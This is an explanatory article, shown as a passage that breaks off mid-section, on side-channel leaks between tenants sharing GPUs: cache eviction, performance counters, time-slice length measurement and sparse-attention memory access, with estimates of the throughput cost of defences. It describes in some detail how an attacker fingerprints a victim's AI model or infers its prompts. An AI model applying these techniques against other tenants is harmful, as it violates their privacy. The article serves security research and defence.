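# Side-channel attacks on shared GPUs and the throughput cost of defending against them

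## How GPUs are shared, how they leak and how the cost of a defence is counted

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time an operation takes, from which an observer can infer what another program is doing. Cloud providers share graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, among customers because the chips are expensive and many jobs do not need a whole one. Sharing creates side channels because one customer's program can measure the effects of another's. Providers can close many of these leaks by isolating customers from one another, but this leaves hardware idle or makes it do extra work.

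Two tenants, customers who do not trust each other, might share a GPU. One runs a language model that answers questions for a clinic, and the other runs a small program that repeatedly reads the same block of its own data and records how long each read takes. While the clinic's model is idle, the reads are fast and even. When a question comes in, the model's data pushes the second tenant's data out of a cache that both programs use, and the reads slow down in a pattern that depends on the model. This continues until the answer is complete. If the second tenant has already recorded such patterns from copies of well-known models, it can often tell which model is running and roughly how long its answer was, without ever accessing the clinic's data.

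### The parts of a GPU and the work of a language model

The basic compute unit of an NVIDIA GPU is the streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Gu, Levine and colleagues ran most of the experiments in *Behind Bars* on the H100, a data-centre GPU with 132 SMs. Each SM has its own small caches. On the H100, all SMs share a 50-megabyte L2 cache, which sits between them and 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. Reading data from the L2 cache is much faster than reading it from GPU memory, and most cache attacks rely on this difference in timing. Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations, so reaching an address also takes longer when its translation is not in the TLB.

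A program running on the CPU launches kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU and each do one step, such as a matrix multiplication. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 launches in a single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model by current standards. Some steps take longer than others, so the gaps between launches vary in a pattern that depends on the model's architecture. Anyone who can detect the launches can therefore use this pattern to come close to identifying the model, without access to its weights or text.

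Inference, the process of producing an answer, has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The phases look different to an outside observer because prefill kernels tend to run longer and follow each other at wider intervals, while decode runs many short kernels in quick succession. Decode repeats once per token, so longer answers take longer to decode. Longer prompts also lengthen prefill, though for some small models prefill is so short that the difference is hard to measure.

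### Why providers share, and the arrangements they use

Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guardian* that compute and memory per GPU have grown so much that a single application, and even more so a single kernel, often leaves some unused. Red Hat makes a related point in *GPU sharing methods*, written for companies that run their own clusters. Applications differ in how much compute they need, so matching resources to the job cuts the cost of deployment. Suppose a kernel can keep only 40 of an H100's 132 SMs busy. If one customer has the whole chip, the other 92 SMs, about 70 percent of the total, are idle while the kernel runs.

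The ways of sharing run from one program that serves everybody to a separate machine for each tenant.

| Arrangement | How tenants run | What they still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| One serving process | Requests from many users run together in one program | The model, its memory, all caches |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Several programs at once | L2 cache, memory bandwidth, often the SMs |
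| Time slicing | One program at a time, in turn | The whole GPU, in succession |
| Virtual GPU | In turn or in partitions, depending on the set-up | As for time slicing or MIG |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | At once, each in a hardware partition | The bus to the CPU, some chip-wide functions |
| A whole GPU each | At once, on separate chips | The server's memory and CPUs |
| A whole server each | On separate machines | The data-centre network |

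A public chatbot typically works in the first way, with only the serving software keeping users apart. The hardware does little to separate them. According to the *Concepts* page of NVIDIA's MIG guide, parallel queues of work inside one process share an address space, the SMs, the caches and the memory bandwidth, and an error in any queue affects the whole process.

MPS is NVIDIA's way of running several programs on one GPU at once without partitioning its caches or memory paths. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* recommends it for processes that are each too small to saturate a GPU. An operator can cap the share of the GPU that a client uses, but the cap does not reserve that share for the client, and kernels from different clients may run on the same SM. A newer option gives each client its own SMs and, according to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, also keeps some faults from spreading between clients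 from driver release 610 onward. Clients still share the L2 cache and memory bandwidth.

Published descriptions disagree on whether MPS isolates its clients' memory. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, write that it lacks address-space isolation and is unsuitable for multi-tenant systems, while NVIDIA describes the address spaces as fully isolated. Either way, Pavlidakis and colleagues concluded that only cooperating applications should use MPS, because they found that one client's illegal memory access brought down the MPS server and every program running beside it. By default, an MPS server accepts only one Linux user, and NVIDIA tells administrators to make sure that isolation between users can be disregarded before they lift that rule. Attacks demonstrated between MPS processes therefore matter a great deal in a shared university cluster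 but much less in a cloud that never puts strangers under MPS. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026), for instance, runs the attacker and victim side by side as MPS processes.

NVIDIA GPUs use time slicing by default. A hardware scheduler runs each program for a short interval, then saves its state to GPU memory and brings in the next. Only one program is active at any moment, and Pavlidakis and colleagues note that the driver also clears the TLB at each switch. This protects data well, but switching takes time, and a small job leaves most of the chip idle during its turn.

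Virtual GPUs fit only loosely between time slicing and MIG, because the name doesn't specify how the provider shares the hardware. Each virtual machine gets what looks like its own GPU, with separate address spaces. The provider may do this by slicing time, by partitioning the hardware, or, as NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* explains, by slicing time within a single partition. To know which leaks are possible, a customer has to ask which method the provider uses.

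MIG splits one GPU into up to seven instances. The smallest instance on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, has a seventh of the SMs and an eighth of both the memory and the L2 cache. NVIDIA promises in the *Introduction* to its MIG guide that each instance has its own path through the entire memory system: the ports of the on-chip network, the cache banks, the memory controllers and the lines to memory. All instances share the bus between GPU and CPU. Gu and colleagues and *PAGE404* (2026) both report signals that nonetheless cross between instances.

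A tenant with a whole GPU still shares the server with other tenants. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker on one GPU who detects a victim on another by timing reads from the server's main memory. A tenant with a whole server is not exposed to this attack.

### Where the signal comes from

Most of the signals come from contention or from eviction. Contention occurs when two programs need the same unit, such as an SM, a memory controller or a bus, at the same time and one has to wait. The waiting program can measure its own delay. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* reports that a single warp, a group of 32 threads, could slow a neighbour's kernel by tens to hundreds of times by keeping the unit that handles memory reads constantly busy. Those experiments tested sabotage rather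 than spying, but a resource on which one program can delay another this much may also leak a timing signal.

Eviction happens because caches have limited space. A cache is divided into small groups of slots called sets, and each piece of data can go into only one set. In the H100's L2 cache, every set has 16 slots. When a set is full, new data displaces old. Prime+Probe, which researchers developed on CPUs and later adapted to GPUs, uses this displacement to detect a victim's activity. The attacker fills certain sets with its own data, lets the victim run, and then reads the data back. A slow read means that somebody else has used that set in the meantime. By repeating these steps, the attacker learns when the victim was active and which regions of the cache it touched.

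Contention ends when the programs stop overlapping, so running them in turns removes much of it. Evicted data, however, stays out of the cache after a turn ends, and an attacker can detect the eviction in a later turn unless the cache has been cleared in between. Partitioning the cache stops attacker and victim from evicting each other's data because they no longer share any cache sets. Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that Prime+Probe fails between MIG instances.

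### Measuring a leak in bits per second

A covert channel deliberately sends information through the same kind of signal as a side channel. Wang and Oswald use the customary names "trojan" for the sender and "spy" for the receiver. The trojan might access a shared cache repeatedly to send a 1 and pause to send a 0, while the spy times its own reads. Researchers build covert channels partly because a malicious program with access to secrets could use one to leak them, and partly because the bit rate measures how much a shared resource can leak.

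Raw speed alone would be misleading, since a sender can always go faster at the price of more mistakes. The usual correction is channel capacity:

C = R(1 − H(e))

Here R is the raw bit rate and e the share of bits that arrive wrong. H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that the errors leave about each bit:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

When there are no errors, H is 0 and every bit counts fully toward the capacity. When the error rate is one half, H is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the received bits are no better than random guesses.

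A hypothetical channel sends 2,000 bits a second with 10 percent of them wrong. H(0.1) is about 0.469, so the capacity is 2,000 × (1 − 0.469), or about 1,060 bits a second. If the sender doubles its speed to 4,000 bits a second and the error rate rises to 25 percent, H(0.25) is about 0.811 and the capacity drops to about 755 bits a second. Because a faster channel can carry less information, careful researchers test a range of speeds and report the highest capacity.

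The formula assumes that errors are flipped bits, independent of each other and equally likely in both directions. Real channels also lose bits and pick up spurious ones. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 83 papers on side-channel attacks from 2014 to 2024. They found that some papers count only flips while others also count losses and insertions, so the same error percentage can describe quite different channels. They identified 19 recurring flaws in how these attacks are evaluated and found an average of 5.72 per paper. They also warn that results from a quiet laboratory machine cannot be meaningfully compared with results from a cloud, which applies to nearly every figure in this field.

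A covert channel's high capacity also does not mean that an attacker can steal secrets at the same rate. The sender in a covert channel cooperates by choosing the strongest available signal and keeping to an agreed timing, and a victim does neither. A low-capacity channel can still do harm when the secret is as small as a single number per request. The channel between separate GPUs carries only 20 bits a second, but *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* also recovered the lengths of a language model's answers through it.

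### What the attacker has, and what the scores mean

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) separates attackers with physical access, who can hold a probe to a chip, from remote attackers, who use only software. Attackers on shared GPUs are remote. Typically, the attacker is an ordinary customer with no special privileges, whose program runs on the same GPU or server as the victim's. Experiments usually assume this arrangement, called co-location, and the researchers put both programs on one machine themselves. An attack's chance of success in a commercial cloud is therefore the success rate measured under co-location multiplied by the chance that the attacker is co-located with the chosen victim.

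Gu and colleagues describe a typical attack of this kind. Their attacker shares no data with the victim and cannot use NVIDIA's profiling tool, which normally requires privileges, but can read a clock on the GPU. The attacker first runs each candidate model repeatedly, records a timing trace of every run and trains a classifier to match traces to models. The attacker then records one trace of the victim and uses the classifier to identify the victim's model. The test covered 20 public models, with 300 traces of each, recorded with varying prompts. The average F1 score was 94.28 percent.

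F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only if both are. Precision (P) is the share of runs the classifier labels as model X that are actually X, and recall (R) is the share of actual runs of X that it labels as X. Random guessing among 20 equally frequent models would score about 5 percent, so 94 percent is strong evidence that the traces carry information about the model.

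This result is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a given customer. A classifier of this kind has to pick one of its 20 candidates, even when the victim runs a private model that the attacker could never have recorded. The test traces came from the same machine as the training traces, with no third program running. Gu and colleagues also assumed that the victim handles one request at a time. A busy service processes requests in batches, and they concede that an attacker can then see a set of answer lengths but cannot reliably match them to prompts.

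The reliability of an attacker's classifier also depends on how common its target is. Suppose an attacker looks for one rare model, which 20 out of 10,000 victims use, with a classifier that catches 95 percent of that model's users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else. It flags 19 real users and about 100 others, so about five out of six alarms are false. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here because a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

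### Counting what a defence costs

The natural unit for the cost of a defence is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of one GPU that the provider pays for, whether or not it is busy. The cost is expressed as a ratio of useful work per GPU-hour with the defence to useful work per GPU-hour without it. For a language model, useful work means answers that reach customers, counted in tokens or completed requests. Encrypting data in transit or recomputing a discarded KV cache keeps the hardware busy but adds nothing to that count. A ratio of 0.8 means a fifth of the capacity is lost, so the provider needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many GPUs to serve the same customers.

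Many papers instead report slowdown, which is how much longer a protected program takes to run. Slowdown can miss most of the lost throughput. Suppose a provider divides a GPU in half between two tenants, and one stops submitting work. The other tenant's program may run exactly as fast as it always has on its half, so its slowdown is zero. But half the chip is idle, and if other customers' work was waiting for it, the ratio is near 0.5.

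The capacity disappears in three ways. Some resources drop out altogether because the arrangement leaves them to no one. A feature of recent NVIDIA GPUs that divides a chip for speed, with no security purpose, shows what this looks like: NVIDIA gives the example of a B200 with 148 SMs that becomes two devices of 70, which leaves 8 SMs, or 5 percent, in neither. Other resources belong to a tenant who is not using them at the moment, while the isolation rule forbids anyone else to borrow them. Both losses are stranded capacity: hardware that is paid for and working but that an isolation rule keeps from useful work. The remaining loss is overhead, the extra work that the defence itself creates. Guardian, the system of Pavlidakis and colleagues, checks every memory access so that programs on a shared GPU cannot read each other's data, and this made applications 9 percent slower on average than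 when they ran unprotected. (Guardian does not defend against side channels, but its checks cost time in the same way.)

Let *a* be the share of capacity that no one may use, *b* the share of the rest that sits idle because no one may borrow it, and *c* the extra work per unit of useful work. Then

ratio = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 + c)

In an invented example, a GPU could do 100 units of useful work an hour. Partitioning leaves 10 percent of that capacity unused, so 90 units remain. Idle tenants leave 20 percent of those unused, so 72 remain. The defence adds 20 percent extra work, so 72/1.2 = 60 units reach customers and the ratio is 0.6. The total loss is 40 percent, rather than the 50 percent found by adding the three percentages, because each loss applies only to what remains after the previous ones. To deliver the original 100 units an hour, the provider has to buy two thirds more GPUs.

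The multiplication gives a first estimate, which can be too high or too low. Idle capacity reduces throughput only if work was waiting for it, so *b* should count only the idle time that another tenant would have filled. A provider with spare GPUs overnight, for example, loses little by keeping tenants apart then. Losses can also overlap. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory may do some extra arithmetic without finishing any later, or run almost as fast with a few SMs missing. A measurement of the whole system's throughput under a realistic load, if one exists, is better than a product of three estimates.

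The measured slowdown from a defence also depends on the baseline. Pavlidakis and colleagues found Guardian 4.84 percent slower than MPS, but it improved the total execution time of programs on the same GPU by 37 percent compared with time slicing, in which customers take turns. A provider would therefore lose a little speed by switching to Guardian from MPS but gain a lot by switching from time slicing.

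## GPUs shared by taking turns: counter readings and time-slice lengths

The first attacks from one GPU program on another relied on figures that NVIDIA's software made available to any user. NVIDIA GPUs have performance counters, which count hardware events such as cache misses and memory reads. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. The programming libraries also let a program check how much GPU memory is free. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) used both as side channels in *Rendered Insecure*.

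A program could read counters only for its own kernels, but other programs on the GPU can affect those counts. For example, when another program evicts the first program's data from a shared cache, the first program's count of cache misses rises. Free memory is reported for the whole GPU, so it falls whenever any program allocates memory.

### Performance counters and NVIDIA's restriction

In the attack on a neural network, the victim was a small benchmark program that runs backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights. The researchers varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and ran each size ten times. Meanwhile, the attacker's program kept caches, memory and arithmetic units busy and recorded its own counters after each of 100 short kernels. A classifier trained on these records identified the input layer's size with 88.6 percent precision and an F1 score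 of 86.6 percent.

The researchers recovered only a single number, though they call this model recovery. They did not recover the network's weights or the number and types of its layers. Ten runs per size is also a small sample. The journal version, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), describes the attack as a proof of concept.

Both programs ran at the same time, under MPS, so the result does not carry over directly to time slicing. Another experiment in *Rendered Insecure* is closer to time slicing, because the paper found that compute kernels and graphics work alternate on the GPU instead of running together. An attacker's compute program repeatedly read its counters while Chrome loaded one of 200 popular websites, and the classifier identified the site with 93 percent precision. Traces of the browser's work must therefore have survived the switch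 between programs, probably as data missing from caches and extra memory traffic. The journal version reports the same effect between two compute programs. After a switch, the attacker's next kernel runs less efficiently, and its counters vary with the parameters of the victim's model. The paper gives no accuracy figure for that case.

The memory query worked about as well on websites, with about 90 percent precision, because each page needs a characteristic series of memory allocations. It also revealed when a user pressed a key in a password box, since the browser redrew the box each time. But in the journal version, a classifier trained on full-screen windows fell below 10 percent precision when the window was smaller. (The conference paper had reported 82 and 63 percent accuracy for two smaller windows.) Estimating the window's size first and then using a classifier trained for that size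 brought precision back above 90 percent.

The researchers also tested two ways of weakening the memory query, using 50 websites. When they limited the attacker to two queries a second, down from about 16,000, the classifier still reached about 40 percent precision, against 2 percent for guessing. Rounding the answers to steps of 8 megabytes reduced precision to about 7 percent. Rounding worked better because most allocations were much smaller than a step, so they no longer showed up.

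The researchers also built a covert channel from the same query. Limiting the query rate looked far more effective against this channel, cutting it from about 4,000 bits a second to 2. But two queries a second were still enough to pick the right website out of 50 fairly often, because identifying one of 50 sites takes less than 6 bits of information and a page takes some time to load.

NVIDIA took a blunter approach and closed the counters to ordinary users. In a notice of 9 November, NVIDIA (2018) rated the flaw 2.2 out of 10 for severity, which counts as low. Ubuntu's entry for the same flaw, *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), lists it at 5.5, or medium, and lists local access to the machine as a requirement for an attack. Tenants on a shared machine have local access as part of the service, so this requirement protects them from outsiders but not from each other.

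NVIDIA says the restriction applies from driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. It is still the default, but an administrator can lift it by following Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a help page that the cloud provider Crusoe updated in March 2026.

This fix does not reduce throughput. Every SM remains available, no tenant's share sits idle and the GPU does no extra work, so *a*, *b* and *c* in the formula for capacity are all zero. However, developers without administrator rights cannot use profiling tools such as Nsight Compute. NVIDIA warned users of one older profiler that every attempt without those rights would produce only an error message. Some programs may stay slower than necessary because their developers cannot see what slows them down, but NVIDIA gives no figure for this. If an administrator gives everyone on a shared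 machine access to the counters again, the side channel returns.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues got round the restriction in *Leaky DNN* (2020), as Kim, Lim and colleagues describe in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (USENIX Security 2026). The attacker and the victim had separate virtual machines on one GPU. The attacker replaced the driver in its own virtual machine with an older, unpatched version and could read the counters again. The victim was training a multilayer perceptron (a simple network of fully connected layers) or one of two image models, ZFNet and VGG16. Wei, Zhang and colleagues used the counter readings to infer hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training.

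Mohammadi and colleagues describe the result as the recovery of architectural details and layer dimensions, which is much more than the size of one layer. They attribute the leak to delays when the GPU switches between programs, whereas Kim and colleagues class it as an attack based on counter readings. The two accounts are compatible, because a kernel that starts just after a switch may have to fetch evicted data again, which changes both its running time and its counter readings.

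*Leaky DNN* showed that a tenant who controls the driver can undo the restriction on counter readings by installing an older version that lacks it. Providers can prevent this without leaving hardware idle by controlling which driver version runs. Even with the restriction in place, the GPU switches between programs at times that depend on what each program is doing, and Kim and colleagues found that an ordinary user can measure those times without counters.

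### How an almost empty program measures its neighbour's turn

Under time slicing, the GPU's scheduler cycles through the programs that have work waiting and gives each a slice of time. Slices have a maximum length so that one very long kernel can't hold up other programs until it finishes. If a program runs out of submitted work sooner, say after half a millisecond, the scheduler moves on to avoid leaving the GPU idle. The length of a slice therefore depends on the work the program has submitted, up to the maximum.

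NVIDIA had not published the details, so Kim and colleagues measured the maximum length of a time slice. They timed a kernel that only counted in a loop, first alone and then alongside a program that multiplied matrices in kernels of about 1.8 milliseconds. Short counting kernels took the same time in both cases. Once the counting kernel was about 2.1 milliseconds long, sharing the GPU added roughly 2 milliseconds to its measured time, because the scheduler interrupted it to give the other program a turn. The time jumped again whenever the kernel became long enough to need another slice. They concluded that a slice lasts at most about 2 milliseconds, and they found the same limit on all three GPUs they tested.

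The attack uses a counting kernel slightly longer than one slice. The scheduler has to split it in two, and exactly one of the victim's slices falls in between, hence the "sandwich" in the name. The attacker measures the time from start to finish:

measured time = attacker's own running time + victim's slice + overhead

The attacker knows its own running time from a test without the victim, and the overhead was a fairly steady 0.2 milliseconds. In one experiment, a kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds alone took about 3.2 milliseconds next to another program, so the other program's slice lasted 3.2 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.5 milliseconds, which matched the length of its kernels. Repeating the measurement gives the attacker a long series of slice lengths.

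The attacker also needs a clock that keeps running during the victim's turn. On recent GPU models, the GPU's own clock stops for a program when its turn ends. Kim and colleagues instead used the timestamps that NVIDIA's programming library provides for developers to time their work. These are precise to half a microsecond, and ordinary users can read them.

The counting kernel runs as a single thread and hardly touches memory, so it does not have to compete with the victim for a cache or an arithmetic unit. Partitioning the cache would not stop this attack, and neither does restricting the performance counters. Under time slicing, the kernel still holds the whole GPU during its turns, more than a hundred SMs on a large chip, while one thread counts. This slows the victim's work, but so would a harmless program sharing the GPU, so the delay alone is no reason for the victim to suspect an attack.

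Long kernels make a single reading ambiguous. If one of the victim's kernels takes 3 milliseconds, the scheduler splits it into a full slice and a remainder of about 0.9 milliseconds, and the attacker may measure either piece. The pattern over thousands of readings, which repeats with every round of training, distinguishes one model from another.

On the RTX 3080, most readings for the ResNet family of image models fell between 4.5 and 5.0 milliseconds. Subtracting the attacker's 2.5 milliseconds and the overhead of 0.2 leaves 1.8 to 2.3, so these models used nearly all of most slices. Adding batch normalisation, a step after each layer that rescales its results, to another image model, VGG-13, produced additional readings between 3.0 and 4.0 milliseconds, which correspond to slices of only 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds.

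### Twenty image models on three consumer GPUs

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 20 image-recognition models in training, from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet V2 families. Some differ only in the number or width of their layers. The attacker first recorded slice lengths while each model was training, then used them to train a sequence classifier. Each test trace covered one epoch (one pass through the 4,000 training images). The tests used NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti (Turing generation), RTX 3080 (Ampere) and RTX 4090 (Ada Lovelace).

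The mean F1 score was 94.40 percent. It was about 94.8 percent when the victim trained on the images the attacker had used for its recordings, and 94.0 percent when the victim trained on images the attacker had never used. Slice lengths therefore depended mainly on the architecture and hardly at all on the images. This makes the attack more practical, because the attacker does not need the victim's data, but it also means the attacker learns only which architecture on a list the victim used, not the weights or the training images. One epoch was enough for these scores, and training usually runs through the data many times, so the attacker gets many attempts.

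The results were much less stable once other programs shared the GPU. On the RTX 4090 alone, Kim and colleagues added one, two or three copies of a benchmark program as background noise. They varied the number separately for the attacker's recordings and for the attack itself. The mean F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Background programs during recording | One during attack | Two during attack | Three during attack |
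|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 86.99 | 75.39 | 50.16 |
| Two | 69.47 | 82.82 | 70.84 |
| Three | 61.88 | 78.28 | 87.82 |

The average over all nine combinations was 73.74 percent. The average was 85.87 percent when both phases had the same number of background programs and 67.67 percent when the numbers differed, with a worst case of 50.16 percent. Noise itself had a limited effect, and three background programs were no worse than one as long as the attacker had recorded its traces under the same conditions. Most of the loss came from a mismatch between the two phases, as with the browser windows eight years earlier.

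An attacker can partly correct for this noise. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary users can look up how many processes are active on the GPU and how busy it is, which would let an attacker adapt. An attacker with one classifier for each noise level might get closer to 86 percent than to 74. But the test may have been easier than a real attack, because every background program was a copy of the same benchmark and the victim trained on images that the attacker had used. Programs sharing a cloud GPU are more varied, and they start and stop during a recording. Even the worst score is ten times what random guessing among 20 models would achieve, so noise makes the attack less reliable but doesn't prevent it.

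The same method identified websites in Chrome. Among 200 sites, the classifier's first guess was right 92.11 percent of the time under default time slicing and 93.56 percent with MPS on. MPS did not protect the browser because it covers only compute programs, and graphics work still takes turns with them. Two compute programs under MPS run at the same time, and the researchers saw no sign of time slices to measure between them. A provider could therefore use MPS to avoid this leak between two AI jobs, but that would expose both jobs to attacks that require the programs to run simultaneously.

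As in the test by Gu and colleagues, the classifier could only choose from a fixed list, here 20 models or 200 websites that the attacker had recorded beforehand. Its label for a private architecture might be informative if the model were a modified ResNet, or it might be meaningless. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers also did not test a Hopper data-centre GPU, such as the H100, and their Ampere card was a gaming model, not an A100. They did not test language models or inference. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs also use time slicing by default, so the leak probably exists there in some form. But a larger chip finishes the same kernels sooner, and another driver could set a different bound, so the 94 percent figure cannot be carried over to those GPUs. The researchers did not try GPUs from other makers, although they expect the method to work on AMD's and Intel's, which also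 use time slices. They present the work as evidence that the scheduler leaks information and do not claim that their attack is stronger than earlier ones.

### What it would cost to hide the length of a slice

Kim and colleagues propose several defences but did not measure how well any of them protects or how much throughput it loses. The one that would reduce throughput least is to restrict the timestamps, either by reserving them for privileged users or by making them coarser. Like restricting the performance counters, this would leave no hardware idle. The attack distinguished kernels that differed by half a millisecond, a thousand times the precision of the timestamps, so rounding to a hundredth of a millisecond would achieve almost nothing. Rounding to several milliseconds would hide individual slices, but developers could no longer use the timestamps to time short kernels. Kim and colleagues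 doubt that the protection would last, because the schedule would still vary and an attacker might find another way to time it.

A provider could also vary the maximum length of a time slice. The attacker's kernel has to run slightly longer than one slice, so if the maximum changes, the kernel may capture two of the victim's slices or none. NVIDIA's software for GPUs in cars already supports three maximum lengths, depending on a program's priority. Kim and colleagues suggest changing the maximum when a detector flags a possible attack, though their attack would probably escape detectors that watch for unusual cache activity. An attacker might also prepare for each length if there are only three.

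Changing the bound can reduce throughput, because shorter slices mean more switches. Suppose, for example, that each switch takes 0.1 milliseconds. With slices of 2 milliseconds, the extra work *c* is 0.1/2 = 0.05, and the ratio of useful work is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. With slices of 1 millisecond, *c* is 0.1 and the ratio is about 0.91. Halving the slices therefore reduces throughput by between 4 and 5 percent. Longer slices would reduce switching time, but each tenant would wait longer for its next turn.

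If all time slices were exactly the same length, an attacker could learn nothing from their length. Kim and colleagues point to an NVIDIA add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters. The add-on divides a GPU's time into units called replicas, and they argue that tenants with the same number of replicas would get slices of identical length. Whether this works depends on what the GPU does when a tenant runs out of work before its slice ends, and they report no test of that.

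Suppose a job needs 1.2 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond slot and submits nothing more until its next turn. If the scheduler leaves the remaining 0.8 milliseconds idle, it hides the job's length but wastes 0.8/2 = 40 percent of the slot. If it gives the time to the next tenant, none is wasted, but that tenant's turn starts after 1.2 milliseconds and its program can measure this, which leaks the job's length again.

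There is room for a compromise between these two rules, although Kim and colleagues do not propose one. A scheduler could round each slice up to the next half millisecond:

| Rule for a job that needs 1.2 ms | Length of the slot | Share stranded | What a neighbour can learn from the length |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| End when the work runs out | 1.2 ms | 0% | The job's running time |
| Round up to the next 0.5 ms | 1.5 ms | 20% | One of four possible lengths |
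| Always 2 ms | 2 ms | 40% | Nothing |

If slice lengths are rounded to one of four values, each slice reveals at most 2 bits. An attacker who took 200 readings a second would still receive up to 400 bits a second, and identifying one of 20 models takes less than 5 bits in total. Rounding would make similar models harder to tell apart, but on these numbers it would be unwise to rely on it against an attacker who can record for minutes.

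The loss for the GPU as a whole depends on all the tenants in the rotation. If the job that needs 1.2 milliseconds alternates with one that always fills its slot, the GPU does 3.2 milliseconds of work in every 4, so the ratio is 0.8 and the provider needs a quarter more GPUs. If both tenants need only 1.2 milliseconds, the ratio is 0.6 and the provider needs two thirds more. Idle tenants waste the most GPU time, because hiding whether a tenant is active means the GPU can't give that tenant's empty slots to others. If only one of four tenants is working, three quarters of the GPU's time goes unused. In all these cases, the unused time is a loss only if other work was waiting.

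Judging by the slice lengths that Kim and colleagues recorded, the throughput lost to fixed slots could vary widely between jobs. ResNet models in training used 1.8 milliseconds or more of most slices, so a fixed slot of 2 milliseconds would usually be at most a tenth empty. The short slices of VGG-13 with batch normalisation, at 0.3 to 1.3 milliseconds, would leave between 35 and 85 percent of a slot empty. These figures are upper limits because a slice currently ends as soon as the submitted work runs out, even if the program on the CPU is about to send the next kernel. In a reserved slot, that kernel could still start and fill part of the gap, though a provider would have to measure how much.

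Equal time slices hide only how long each turn lasts. Evictions from the L2 cache would still leak information from one turn to the next unless the GPU cleared the cache at every switch, and each tenant would then have to start its turn by fetching its data again.

The remaining proposal is to give each tenant its own MIG partition, so that strangers don't take turns with each other. Kim and colleagues expect this to hide the time slices completely, provided the attacker cannot run a program in the victim's partition. The problem would return if a provider divided a partition's time among several tenants.

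Kim and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA before publication. They say NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but replied that this leak, like others of its kind, is difficult to eliminate entirely without significantly reducing performance. For users with highly sensitive work, NVIDIA recommended MIG and confidential computing on recent server GPUs, so that untrusted programs do not share a GPU with theirs. Kim and colleagues report no figure from NVIDIA for the slowdown. The equal-slice calculation suggests that jobs with short or irregular kernels could plausibly lose a lot of throughput, while jobs that fill their slots would lose little. NVIDIA's advice leaves the present schedule in place and puts the burden of isolation on the tenants who ask for it. NVIDIA offers MIG only on server-grade GPUs, so owners of consumer cards like the three in the experiments cannot use it to partition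 them. Their surest protection is not to run strangers' programs beside their own.

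## Sparse attention: memory accesses that reveal prompts and answers

The lengths of time slices can reveal which model is running, but not what a user asked it. The text itself can leak when a model uses sparse attention, which speeds up the handling of long prompts, because the memory locations the model reads then depend on what the text is about.

### Which stored tokens a model reads

In the attention step, a language model compares the current token with the stored keys of earlier tokens, turns the results into weights and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the stored values. Dense attention, the standard form, reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the memory pages it accesses depend on the length of the text but not on its content.

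Most earlier tokens get almost no weight, so much of this reading is wasted. Sparse attention uses a small computation to estimate which earlier tokens matter, then reads only those. If it selects 10 percent of a 2,000-token prompt, the model reads 200 stored tokens for each new one instead of 2,000. The selection differs between layers and between the attention heads that work in parallel within a layer.

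Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how much the selection depends on the text in *SPARLEAK*. They gave a model the same medical instructions, about 2,000 tokens long, with two queries that differed only in the illness, asthma or obesity. The model selected noticeably different parts of the instructions for each query. The selection also changed with each word of the answer, even between "health" and "healthy".

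The SparLeak attack uses these differences. It monitors the memory pages that hold the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a service puts before every query, rather than the memory that holds the user's words. The parts of the system prompt that the model reads let the attacker infer the topic of the query and the content of the answer.

### Two ways to detect what a neighbour did during its turn

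The attacker and the victim take turns on the GPU, so the attacker needs traces that remain after the victim's turn ends. SparLeak's two measurement techniques come from earlier research.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invalidate+Compare*, found such traces in the L2 cache. On the GPUs they tested, switching between programs empties the small caches inside the SMs but not the L2 cache. Their attacker changes some of its own data and later checks whether the changes have reached GPU memory, which happens when another program's data pushes them out of the cache. This check needs no timer, which helps because read times vary with the GPU's speed. On an RTX 3080, a read from the L2 cache at full speed takes about 530 clock cycles, the same as a read from GPU memory at a quarter of that speed.

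Zhang and colleagues also found that common programs touch nearly every set of the L2 cache during a single turn, so knowing that a victim used a set reveals almost nothing. They instead measured how much of each set the victim had displaced, on a scale from 0 to 7. On desktop computers, they used these measurements to identify websites and the keys pressed on an on-screen keyboard.

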